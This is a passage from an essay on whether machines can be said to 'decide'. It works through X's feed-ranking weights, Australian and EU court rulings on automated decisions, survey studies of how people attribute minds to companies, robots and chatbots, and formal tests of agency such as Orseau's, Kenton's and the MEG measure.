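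You see A first, although you are twice as likely to press Like on B.

X's August weights reverse this. A like still counts 0.5, but a reply now counts 5. There is also an exception. If you and the author follow each other, JOPR found, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises to 20. The same four predictions then give three different results:

| Weights | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
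|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023: like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.1135 | A |
| X, August 2026: like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.100 | 0.105 | B |
| X, August 2026, both authors mutual follows: like 0.5, reply 20 | 0.250 | 0.120 | A |

If *w* is the reply weight, the posts tie when 0.05 + 0.01*w* = 0.10 + 0.001*w*, which gives a *w* of about 5.6. If someone at the company moves the weight past that number, what you see changes, even though nothing about you or the posts has changed.

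The later adjustments can change the order too. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts you don't follow by 0.75. If you follow A's author but not B's, and A's author doesn't follow you, B's score falls from 0.105 to about 0.079 and A ranks first again.

The largest weight in the August code is −234, for reporting a post. Some people divided this by 0.5, the weight of a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. As Antipov explains, X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. The weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will report the post, which on average is over a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. If there is one chance in ten thousand that you will report post B, its score drops by 0.0234, which is enough to put it behind A. The drop does not depend on how many people have already reported B.

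### Three sentences about the feed

Suppose the 2023 weights put post A at the top when you open the app, and you ask a friend why it is there. The friend might say "it thinks you'll like this", "it decided to show you this" or "it values replies".

The first of these is false. If "like" means pressing the button, the system predicts a nine in ten chance that you won't. If it means enjoying the post, the system makes no forecast, because none of its predictions represents enjoyment. Someone who follows Dennett in ascribing beliefs to software could truthfully say that the system thinks there is a one in ten chance you will press Like, but nobody would offer that as a reason to read something. Journalists still use the more flattering wording. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* says the feed relies on signals such as "what it thinks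 users may be interested in".

"It decided to show you this" is true in the selection sense, because thousands of posts could have been at the top and which one got there depended on your history. It is doubtful in the deliberation sense. The formula does weigh considerations, since a likely reply raises a post's score and a likely report lowers it. But a likely reply is a reason to show you a post only if somebody wants replies, and that goal is built into the system, just as the assumption that rooks are worth keeping was built into Shannon's program.

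"It values replies" reports a positive weight. Other things being equal, a higher chance of a reply moves a post up, so the sentence is true in about the same way as "a chess program values rooks". But it misleads about amounts, because people who read that a reply counts ten times as much as a like will conclude that X cares ten times as much about replies. JOPR points out that the weights also make up for how rare an action is, since people like posts far more often than they reply to them. Under the August weights, likes contribute 0.1 to post B's score and replies contribute only 0.005. The arithmetic doesn't support the sentence in the judging sense of "evaluate", where valuing replies would mean holding them to be good, though the managers who chose the weight may well think that replies are good for business.

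### What a chess player could take for granted

A rule assigns both a chess engine's score and a feed's score, and both can be checked. The feed's score is a forecast of the points a post will earn, on average, each time somebody sees it. If Twitter awarded 0.5 points for each like and 13.5 for each reply, posts scoring 0.185 should average 0.185 points per view. The company can count the points to check the forecasts.

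The points in a chess engine serve a goal that its developers and the player agree on, because the rules of chess define winning. A feed has no such rules. Its designers chose engagement as the target, meaning the likes, replies and other reactions the system can count. A reader may suppose that a post is at the top because it is interesting, important or popular, but even a perfect forecast of engagement wouldn't make that true.

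Some evidence suggests that the gap between what recommender systems promote and what users value is large. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored posts against the same values in each user's "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the user has chosen, and "For You" feed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely than others to be amplified into "For You". The researchers suggest this is because people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with.

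People want more from a feed than what they say they value in a survey, since they may have good reasons to read their opponents. The two feeds also draw on different accounts, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the effect comes from the weights. But the comparison does suggest that "the system showed me this because it thinks I'd agree with it" is a poor guess.

If the system predicts that a furious user will reply, and the user does, the prediction is correct, even though the page says that the algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest". The mistake, if there is one, is to treat replies as a sign of interest, and people made it when they chose what the system should predict and how much each prediction should count. Bernstein similarly says that the platforms misinterpret all engagement as a desire for more of the same.

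The network learned to predict replies from what users had done, whereas Shannon's predictions came from a different source. Nobody at X had to write a rule that this user replies to posts about cycling lanes. Each forecast is based partly on the user's own recent behaviour, which creates a loop that chess doesn't have. An engine's score doesn't change whether a chess position is a win or a draw, but a person who sees more posts about cycling lanes has more chances to reply to them, and those replies affect what the person sees next. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this loop. He notes that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but warns that nobody can infer from this how many more people saw them, because the effect depends on how users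 and the system respond to each other.

The loop could also keep a new author invisible, since a post that few people see gets few reactions. To counteract this, X's code moves one little-seen post from a small account up towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. A user who finds a stranger's post there may conclude that the system has detected a hidden interest, but the post may be there as an experiment.

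### Who set the weights

People who object to "the algorithm decided" often complain that the phrase lets the company avoid responsibility. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made a more general version of this complaint in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which lists blaming the computer as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm. In the worked example, A was first in 2023 because somebody at Twitter had set a number at 13.5. A user who says that the algorithm decided doesn't mention anyone who could be asked to justify the result.

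The complaint is strongest for the parts of a recommender that people set by hand. Narayanan found that the code Twitter published didn't include its weights. The company kept them separately because it changed them so often, and had to publish them as well. By McCarthy's definition of a deliberate action, showing A first was deliberate if different intentions would have led to a different result. A lower reply weight would have put B first, so the ranking fits the definition if the weights count as the system's intentions. But it would be odd to call them the system's own intentions when an employee can replace them at any time.

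But "the company decided to show you this post" is usually false if it means that somebody considered the matter, since nobody at X has thought about you and post A. "The algorithm decided" correctly implies that no editor picked the post and no friend sent it. It is also a guide to where to look for the cause. A post may be missing from your feed because the first component never fetched it, because the network predicted that you would ignore it, because the weights favoured other posts, or because a filter classed it as spam. Engineers would fix each of these differently. JOPR found that X applies stricter visibility rules to posts from accounts you don't follow, so an author's followers may see a post that nobody else does, and the author may wrongly blame the ranking.

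Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes allows for both points. A prediction that you might reply triggered the appearance of post A. People at the company chose to structure the system so that such predictions move posts up. Both causes are real, and someone who names one hasn't denied the other. By Dretske's standard, there is also a stronger case that the network acts for reasons than that the company's weights do, because the network's predictions came to have their present form through learning, somewhat as his bird came to avoid the butterfly. The weights are more like the wires that an installer connects to a thermostat.

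The phrase therefore hides who is responsible in some situations but not others. An engineer who tells a colleague that the ranker decided to drop a post is narrowing down a fault. A spokesman who says the same thing in response to a user's complaint is giving an incomplete answer. "Our ranking formula dropped your post, and we chose the formula" would be more honest and hardly longer. Publishing the weights helps only partly because X, according to Business Standard, has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules.

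### A tax letter that no one had decided to send

Nobody has to obey a recommender feed, so it does not decide in the sense of exercising authority. A tax office does make binding decisions, and in 2018 three Australian judges had to rule on whether a computer-generated letter from the country's tax office was such a decision.

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and an officer named Celantano took on the request. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Celantano spoke to Pintarich and the accountant, then keyed some information into a template, and the computer system produced and sent a letter. The letter, dated 8 December,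 said that the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January, and that this figure included an estimated amount for interest. The lump sum was about $317,700 less than the full debt. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

Celantano had never read the letter. He said the sentence about interest shouldn't have been there, and he couldn't explain how it had got in. He had noted the previous week that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office was still considering the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. In May 2016 the office agreed to cancel only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel interest in the letter and couldn't use it again.

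Pintarich lost by two to one, although all three judges thought that the letter, read naturally, meant what he had taken it to mean. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally has two elements, which Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, describes as a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. Although a letter had been sent, neither the Deputy Commissioner nor anyone acting for him had reached a conclusion about the interest. The judges accepted that people might think the result unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often. The court also refused to let Pintarich add late arguments that the letter bound the office as a contract or a promise.

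Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually follows a mental process, but denied that it has to. Courts have a procedure for correcting slips in their own orders, and an order containing a slip is still a decision until somebody corrects it. If a typist had made a mistake in a letter Celantano dictated, and he had signed it without looking, the office couldn't have denied afterwards that a letter had been sent in its name. For Kerr, it mattered whether the act belonged to the normal work of the agency and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Not every official-looking letter would qualify, and he said that a person could safely throw away a tax demand from a dog catcher.

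He also thought that the majority's test was going out of date. Government departments already used computers for bulk decisions, and he said that a human mental process before every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Huggins agreed with him and criticized the High Court for refusing in October 2018 to hear a further appeal.

Kerr's argument about the typist is strong, because Pintarich and his bank had only the letter to rely on. The majority's position is also reasonable, because a stray paragraph in a template should not exhaust a power that Parliament gives to a responsible officer.

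The two-part test causes more trouble when no officer is involved, because then nobody has reached a conclusion. Australian statutes often deal with this by declaring that a computer program's decision counts as an official's decision. Kerr cited one about business names, and Huggins mentions a 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies.

Broader reform has been slow. In 2023 a royal commission on "robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government began consulting on one in November 2024. A separate 2024 privacy law doesn't change the test in *Pintarich*, but from 10 December 2026 it will require many organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people.

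### A credit score that counted as a decision

European law, by contrast, assumes that a decision can be fully automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right would cover almost nothing if every decision needed a human mental process, as the Australian majority held. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by law and explicit consent. A 1995 directive contained an earlier version of it.

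In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine how early in a chain of events a decision occurs. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes that figure to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score. SCHUFA explained in outline how its scoring worked, but treated the details and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

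In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

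So a score can become a decision because of how someone else uses it. If SCHUFA calculated the same number and no lender relied on it, the ruling wouldn't apply. A feed's scores would normally fall outside Article 22 because moving a post down the screen rarely affects anyone as seriously as being refused a loan.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on explanations, in the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. By that standard, X's published weights would help, but a user would also need to know which predictions had mattered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that keeps the word "decision" but says when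 organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

### One word, two purposes

Pintarich and OQ both wanted a court to say that a computer's output was a decision. Pintarich wanted to hold the tax office to the letter he had received, and OQ wanted to make the credit agency explain its score. The courts gave different answers partly because the word serves different purposes in the two laws. In the Australian case, a decision meant that an official had used a power, so the majority looked for an official who had used one. Article 22 uses the word to identify when a person needs protection, so the European court looked at the effect on the applicant. Kerr's test is closer to the European one because it depends on how an act appears to the people it affects.

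Neither court had to decide whether a computer was conscious. The European court didn't require a mental process, and the Australian majority, which did, looked for one in Celantano. Nobody disputed that he could think, and the majority could use his testimony and his note on the file to determine whether he had gone through that process. Even a conscious computer that had weighed every argument about the interest would have failed the majority's test, because nobody had given it the power to cancel Pintarich's debt.

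## Experiments on what people take these words to imply, from 2007

Since 2007, psychologists and philosophers have used surveys and experiments to study what ordinary people think goes on inside a computer that decides something. The judges in the Australian and European cases didn't have to answer that question. Before 2007, philosophers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what it implies to say that a machine decides. The results bear on the first premise of the permissive argument, that people who say this don't imply that the machine is conscious.

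### Agency and experience

For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner collected 2,399 surveys from 2,040 visitors to a website. Most surveys were about a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of 13 characters and said which character in each pair had more of the capacity, or that the two were equal. The characters included a five-year-old girl, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

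The psychologists averaged the ratings and looked for capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. They found two groups, which they called Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and Agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. In the ratings, God had a lot of agency and little experience. Kismet had some agency and hardly any experience, so it did better in comparisons about planning and remembering than in those about hunger and fear.

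These scores are relative, so a robot can score higher than a dead woman on planning even if nobody believes that it plans much. The description of Kismet may also have raised the robot's scores by telling respondents that it "perceives" social signals and sends back "his own".

The study gives better evidence that people separate planning from pain than that they separate planning from consciousness, although it is often a starting point for the claim that people credit machines with agency but not with consciousness. Consciousness, which the survey described as having experiences and being aware of things, was one of the 18 capacities, and it followed both dimensions about equally. On a scale where 1 means that a capacity follows a dimension perfectly, Gray and colleagues found a value of 0.71 for Experience and 0.69 for Agency. The values for pain were 0.89 and 0.41.

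People also draw different moral conclusions from the two dimensions. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). They said they would find it more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency).

### A company that decides but feels no pain

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) included "decide", which was not among the 18 capacities, in a study about companies. People often say that a company intends or decides something, but few think a company can have a headache. Knobe and Prinz asked people to rate how natural ten sentences about the fictional Acme Corporation sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the five sentences about states such as believing and deciding, and from 2.1 to 4.7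 for the five about feelings and experiences.

The philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery repeated the study with 51 students. These are some of the averages they reported:

| What the sentence says of Acme Corporation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product | 6.5 |
| It has just decided to adopt a new marketing plan | 6.2 |
| It believes its profit margin will increase | 5.8 |
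| It is experiencing a sudden urge to advertise online | 4.0 |
| It is experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| It is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |

The students did not find it odd to say that Acme had decided something, though they should have if "decided" implied feeling. This agrees with the result of the cancelling test for the thermostat.

A sentence can sound natural because everyone takes it figuratively, like "this terminal hates me". Adam Arico and colleagues tested for this by asking people to rate sentences on a scale from figuratively true to literally true. People tended to rate sentences like "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true. This result may not carry over to thermostats, because companies are made up of people. When a company adopts a marketing plan, somebody there has usually weighed the reasons, whereas a thermostat has nobody inside it to do so.

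Knobe and Prinz drew a stronger conclusion, that ordinary people have the philosophers' concept of consciousness and don't apply it to companies. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, objected that companies also behave differently from people. They asked 22 other students about sentences that had nothing to do with feelings. "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2, and a sentence about building a factory scored 6.7. A company can't wince or cry out either, which may be why it sounds wrong to say that one feels pain.

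Sytsma and Machery also criticized the wording of another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments. The sentence that Acme "is upset about the court's recent ruling" had scored 5.3, while the sentence that it "is feeling upset" had scored only 1.9. Knobe and Prinz attributed the difference to the word "feeling", but only the first sentence mentioned the ruling. When Sytsma and Machery moved the ruling to the other sentence, "feeling upset" scored 3.9 and "is upset" scored 3.0, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This shows that the extra phrase matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of "feeling" either, since the two sentences still differed in both respects.

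A third experiment varied only the word "feeling". In it, 48 students received a stockbroker's explanation that depression is a drop in activity after a setback, which leaves time to think about mistakes, and that Acme was in such a state. Half then read that Acme "is depressed" and half that it "is feeling depressed". The averages were 4.1 and 4.0. Adding "feeling" evidently doesn't always make people think of experience, so researchers can't rely on it to show when respondents are talking about consciousness.

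These criticisms weaken the claim about what concept people have, but they do less to weaken the permissive argument, which depends only on the more modest finding that people readily say something "decided" even if they wouldn't describe it as being in pain.

### Robots that see red

The philosopher Bryce Huebner asked 95 people about a fictional being that acted just like a human, which removed some of the difference in behaviour between people and machines. The being had either a human or a robot body, and either a brain or a computer processor. Most people agreed that it believed 2 + 2 = 4, whichever version they read about. They were significantly more willing to say that the human with a brain felt pain than that any other version did. Of the 25 people who read about a human body with a processor, 11 agreed that it felt pain, 8 disagreed, and 6 did neither.

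Huebner asked 109 people about happiness. Among the 28 who read about a robot with a processor, the answers did not differ significantly from an even split between agreeing that it could be happy, disagreeing and doing neither. That is too few people to conclude that opinion was evenly divided, but they clearly did not all deny that a robot could be happy. Knobe described the result more simply in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, writing that people were willing to say that the robot believed triangles have three sides but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted.

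Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, used a much simpler robot, with wheels, a camera and arms. In one story it picks out a red box on request, and in another it lets go of a box that gives it an electric shock. People without training in philosophy said that the robot saw red but denied that it felt pain. Philosophers tended to deny both, because they count seeing a colour as an experience. Sytsma and Machery proposed that ordinary people connect experience with whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. In two later experiments by other philosophers, on smells and emotions, this made no difference.

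Seeing red can also mean only detecting it, as a thermostat detects cold. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, discusses this as the most prominent reply to the robot study. He had earlier pointed out that the ratings didn't form two clusters, which they should have if some people meant detecting and others meant experiencing. But the ratings would also form a single cluster if nearly everyone meant detecting. In that case people were using "see" much as they use "decide" in the selection sense, to report what the robot did with its input.

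Reuter argues in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that "consciousness" isn't an everyday word, which is a reason not to ask people directly whether the robot is conscious, though that would be simpler. In a large collection of American English, about 13,000 of the word's 21,011 uses came from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the others meant being awake. In a database of children's conversations, terms of this kind appeared once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story, while "hurt" appeared 4,348 times.

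Even "pain" may not mean what the researchers intend. Reuter and Sytsma told people about a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over. About 70 percent said that during the battle the soldier had pain but didn't feel it, while most philosophers hold that unfelt pain is impossible. Someone who says a robot has no pain may therefore mean that it lacks a body that can be injured. When Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological.

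### What people attribute to chatbots

Unlike Kismet, which communicated through facial expressions and babble, ChatGPT can discuss its own feelings in fluent English. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate, on a 100-point scale, whether ChatGPT had experiences. Two-thirds chose a rating above the bottom of the scale, allowing for some possibility that it did. They included people who thought it very unlikely as well as people who were nearly sure. More frequent users of ChatGPT gave it higher ratings.

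*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, asked instead how likely it was that any AI system with subjective experience would exist by the end of 2024. The median answer was 5 percent among 838 members of the American public and 1 percent among 582 AI researchers.

People still attribute more agency than experience to AIs. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including several kinds of AI. They gave the AIs low to moderate agency, between inanimate objects and ants, and little experience. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. This is compatible with Colombatto and Fleming's result, since a person can think that ChatGPT just might have some kind of experience without believing that it suffers. The modest agency score is more surprising, because a chatbot can write a business plan.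 Perhaps people rated ants higher because they think that ants act for themselves and chatbots don't.

In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming had 410 people rate a language model's mental states and then make decisions they could revise after reading its advice. People who rated the model as more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more experience followed it less.

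All of these people answered before the models of 2026 existed, and opinions may have shifted since. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Tools to Thieves*, collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and calculated that the metaphors became 34 percent more human-like during that time.

These results aren't evidence about whether a chatbot feels anything. Frequent and occasional users in Colombatto and Fleming's survey were rating the same product, which can't have been more conscious for the people who used it every day. Some users may have noticed something that others missed, but we can't tell from the ratings which users did.

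### Mental verbs in the news

Unlike survey respondents, journalists use mental verbs about machines without a researcher prompting them. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, searched news articles for verbs such as "thinks" and "knows" alongside "AI" and "ChatGPT". Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous* reports that the collection contained more than 20 billion words from 20 countries.

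They expected to find a lot of humanizing language and were surprised, according to News From The States, that journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms. "AI" was most often paired with "needs", which appeared 661 times, and "ChatGPT" with "knows", which appeared only 32 times. Many of these uses weren't human-like in context. "AI needs a lot of data" no more implies a mind than "the car needs petrol" does, and "AI needs to be regulated" is about what people ought to do. Counting only the verbs would have overstated how often journalists treated AI as a person.

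*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* looks at whole articles and reports that 45.5 percent of those mainly about language models presented the technology as an agent, meaning something that acts, but only 8.8 percent did so in explicitly mental terms. The first figure is compatible with the analysis above, though it seems to conflict with it, because journalists can write that a chatbot "chose", "refused" or "attacked" without mentioning what it thinks.

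### Changing the words and asking the hearers

Readers may infer something about a machine's feelings even if the writer implies nothing about them. To test this, researchers have to describe the same machine to different people in different words. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products. Some read descriptions that presented a product as thinking, acting or communicating, or that used biological metaphors. Others read versions without this human-like wording. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. The effect of the wording seemed to depend on the product and the kind of human-like language.

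Critics of human-like language often warn that it makes people trust machines too much. This result is evidence against a simple version of that warning. It is weaker evidence about whether people infer that machines have feelings, because those who do may trust a machine less, as in the advice experiment.

A machine that talks about itself supplies some of the words used to describe it. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". People rated its information as more accurate and less risky when it said "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice had a more general effect, making the system seem more human-like as well as more accurate.

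Bongsu Kang and colleagues addressed feeling more directly in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025). They asked 123 people to judge how conscious Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, seemed in 99 passages it had written. It seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, and less conscious when it concentrated on knowledge. The passages differed in many ways, so we can't attribute the effect to any particular verb.

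The description of a machine can also affect how people react to it. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, found that reading that a computer could feel made people uneasy, even though it didn't look human. Reading that a computer could plan and act did not have the same effect. So people can read about a machine's agency without reacting as they do to descriptions of its experience, at least when the text describes only one of the two. A chatbot describes both when it says it was worried and then says "I decided".

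None of these experiments changed only the verb and then asked about feelings. Experimenters could tell half the participants that a thermostat "decided to turn on the heating" and the other half that it "turned on the heating", then ask everyone whether it can feel anything. They could repeat this with a chatbot that "decided to refuse" or "refused" a request. Both halves would probably give the same answers about the thermostat, because people know what a thermostat is. They are much less sure what a chatbot is, so the verb might influence their answers more.

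## Formal tests of when a system counts as an agent, from 2018

Surveys can show which machines people will describe as having goals, but not whether the description fits. Since 2018, computer scientists, many of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to make "it acts for a goal" a testable claim. Three of their tests draw on Dennett's intentional stance and give different results for the thermostat.

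### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. An observer who begins by thinking the two equally likely, and then watches the system, should end up with this probability that it is an agent:

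P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*d + *M*g)

*M*g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to what the system did, and *M*d is the same for the device descriptions. Each is a weighted average over many descriptions. One version expresses McCarthy's preference for economy numerically by giving a description ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight.

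Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle reacted only to the square in front of it and its last move. In the agent description, it was heading for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was clearly more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent description was still more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. But when the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent description was more probable only if it allowed for a change of goal.

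They placed the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple. Suppose that the rule with limits at 19 and 21 °C takes 20 bits to write down. The agent description takes 24, because it needs the goal of keeping the room in that range and also some reason for leaving the heater alone between the limits, such as a dislike of switching. If both predict every switching with certainty, only their lengths matter:

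P(device) = 2^(−20) / (2^(−20) + 2^(−24)) = 16/17, or about 94 percent

Watching for another year would make no difference, since both descriptions would still be right. The shorter description is more probable, but which one is shorter depends partly on the language the observer chooses. In a language with a short expression for "keep it within these limits", the agent description might take only 18 bits, and the probability that the system is a device would fall to 20 percent.

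### A thermostat wired to a cooler

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that a test based only on what a system actually does may count a stone as an agent if the stone happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They proposed to count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. The stone does not qualify, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

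The main example is a mouse on ice, which can choose to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. A mouse that has learned this should start choosing left.

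Under the full definition, a variable is a decision if the rule behind it responds to a change in how some later variable works, and also stops responding once the decision has no effects. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means in a similar way. The mouse's position is only a means of getting cheese, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up.

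Kenton and colleagues then imagined changing the heater so that it cools the room. At 18.8 °C, our thermostat would switch it on, the room would get colder, and the thermostat would leave it on. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent on this test. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a thermostat that switched the heater on when the room was warm. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count that system as an agent.

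This test requires more than the feedback that interested the cyberneticists, because a thermostat that corrects for an open window is following the same rule as before. A thermostat with a little extra software that detected that "on" was making the room colder, and reversed its signals, would pass the test on its own, without its designers.

Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process that trains a network as an agent, but generally not the network itself once it has stopped learning. Dretske also looked to a system's history, but in his view a learned state can still be a reason after the learning has stopped. *Discovering Agents* concedes that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes this its main point. Whether a thermostat counts as an agent can depend on where someone draws its boundary or how they understand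 its goal.

### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a score, which they called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is how much better you can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by supposing that it chooses at random. For a single decision with *n* options:

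MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

π_β(*d* | *s*) = e^(β·E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ e^(β·E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it chooses, and *U* is a numerical measure of how well the goal has been met. The sum runs over all the options *d*′, and the average is over the system's actual behavior. The second line is the prediction, and β sets how reliably the imagined system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random. For a series of decisions, the scores are added together, and the prediction also depends on later consequences.

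MacDermott and colleagues worked this out for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, where *U* is +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for chance. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

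A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict its movements from the cheese just as well. Similarly, if the goal is to get the room back into range and we count only readings outside it, a thermostat wired to a cooler scores 0.69 per reading by always making the worse of two choices, the same as an ordinary thermostat that always makes the better one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving a minus sign to the score of anything that does worse than chance would fix this.

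The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach by chance. In a small grid world, enlarging the target area lowered the score of the best policies for reaching it, because arriving there became weaker evidence that anything had been aiming for it.

### A chess engine and a recommender

The tests' results differ more for complicated machines. The last column below gives each system's maximum possible score for one choice, assuming 30 legal moves in a chess position and 3,000 candidate posts for the top of a feed.

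| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | nearly a tie | not an agent without its designers | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Chess network without search | agent for any realistic number of games | not an agent without its training | ln 30 = 3.4 |
| Short chess program that searches | agent at first, device after enough games | agent, if it can read new rules | ln 30 = 3.4 |
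| Recommender with a trained network | agent for any realistic period | not an agent without its retraining | ln 3,000 = 8.0 |

Orseau and colleagues discussed a close relative of the chess network, the part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that can play well without search. A device description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. But the goal predicts the moves imperfectly. Suppose that it typically gives the move played a probability of one half, while the program's own code predicts every move. The goal then needs one extra bit per move to specify what was played. If the code of a program like Shannon's is 50,000 bits longer than the goal, the device description becomes the shorter one overall after 50,000 moves, or about 1,250 games. For a network with millions of weights, this would take more games than anyone will ever watch.

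For the adaptation test, suppose rooks start to move diagonally. A searching program that reads the rules from a file will find the new best moves as soon as someone edits the file. A network without search has to train again. You could object that editing the file amounts to redesigning the program. Kenton and colleagues require that the system be made aware of the change, and it isn't obvious what counts as making a chess program aware of something.

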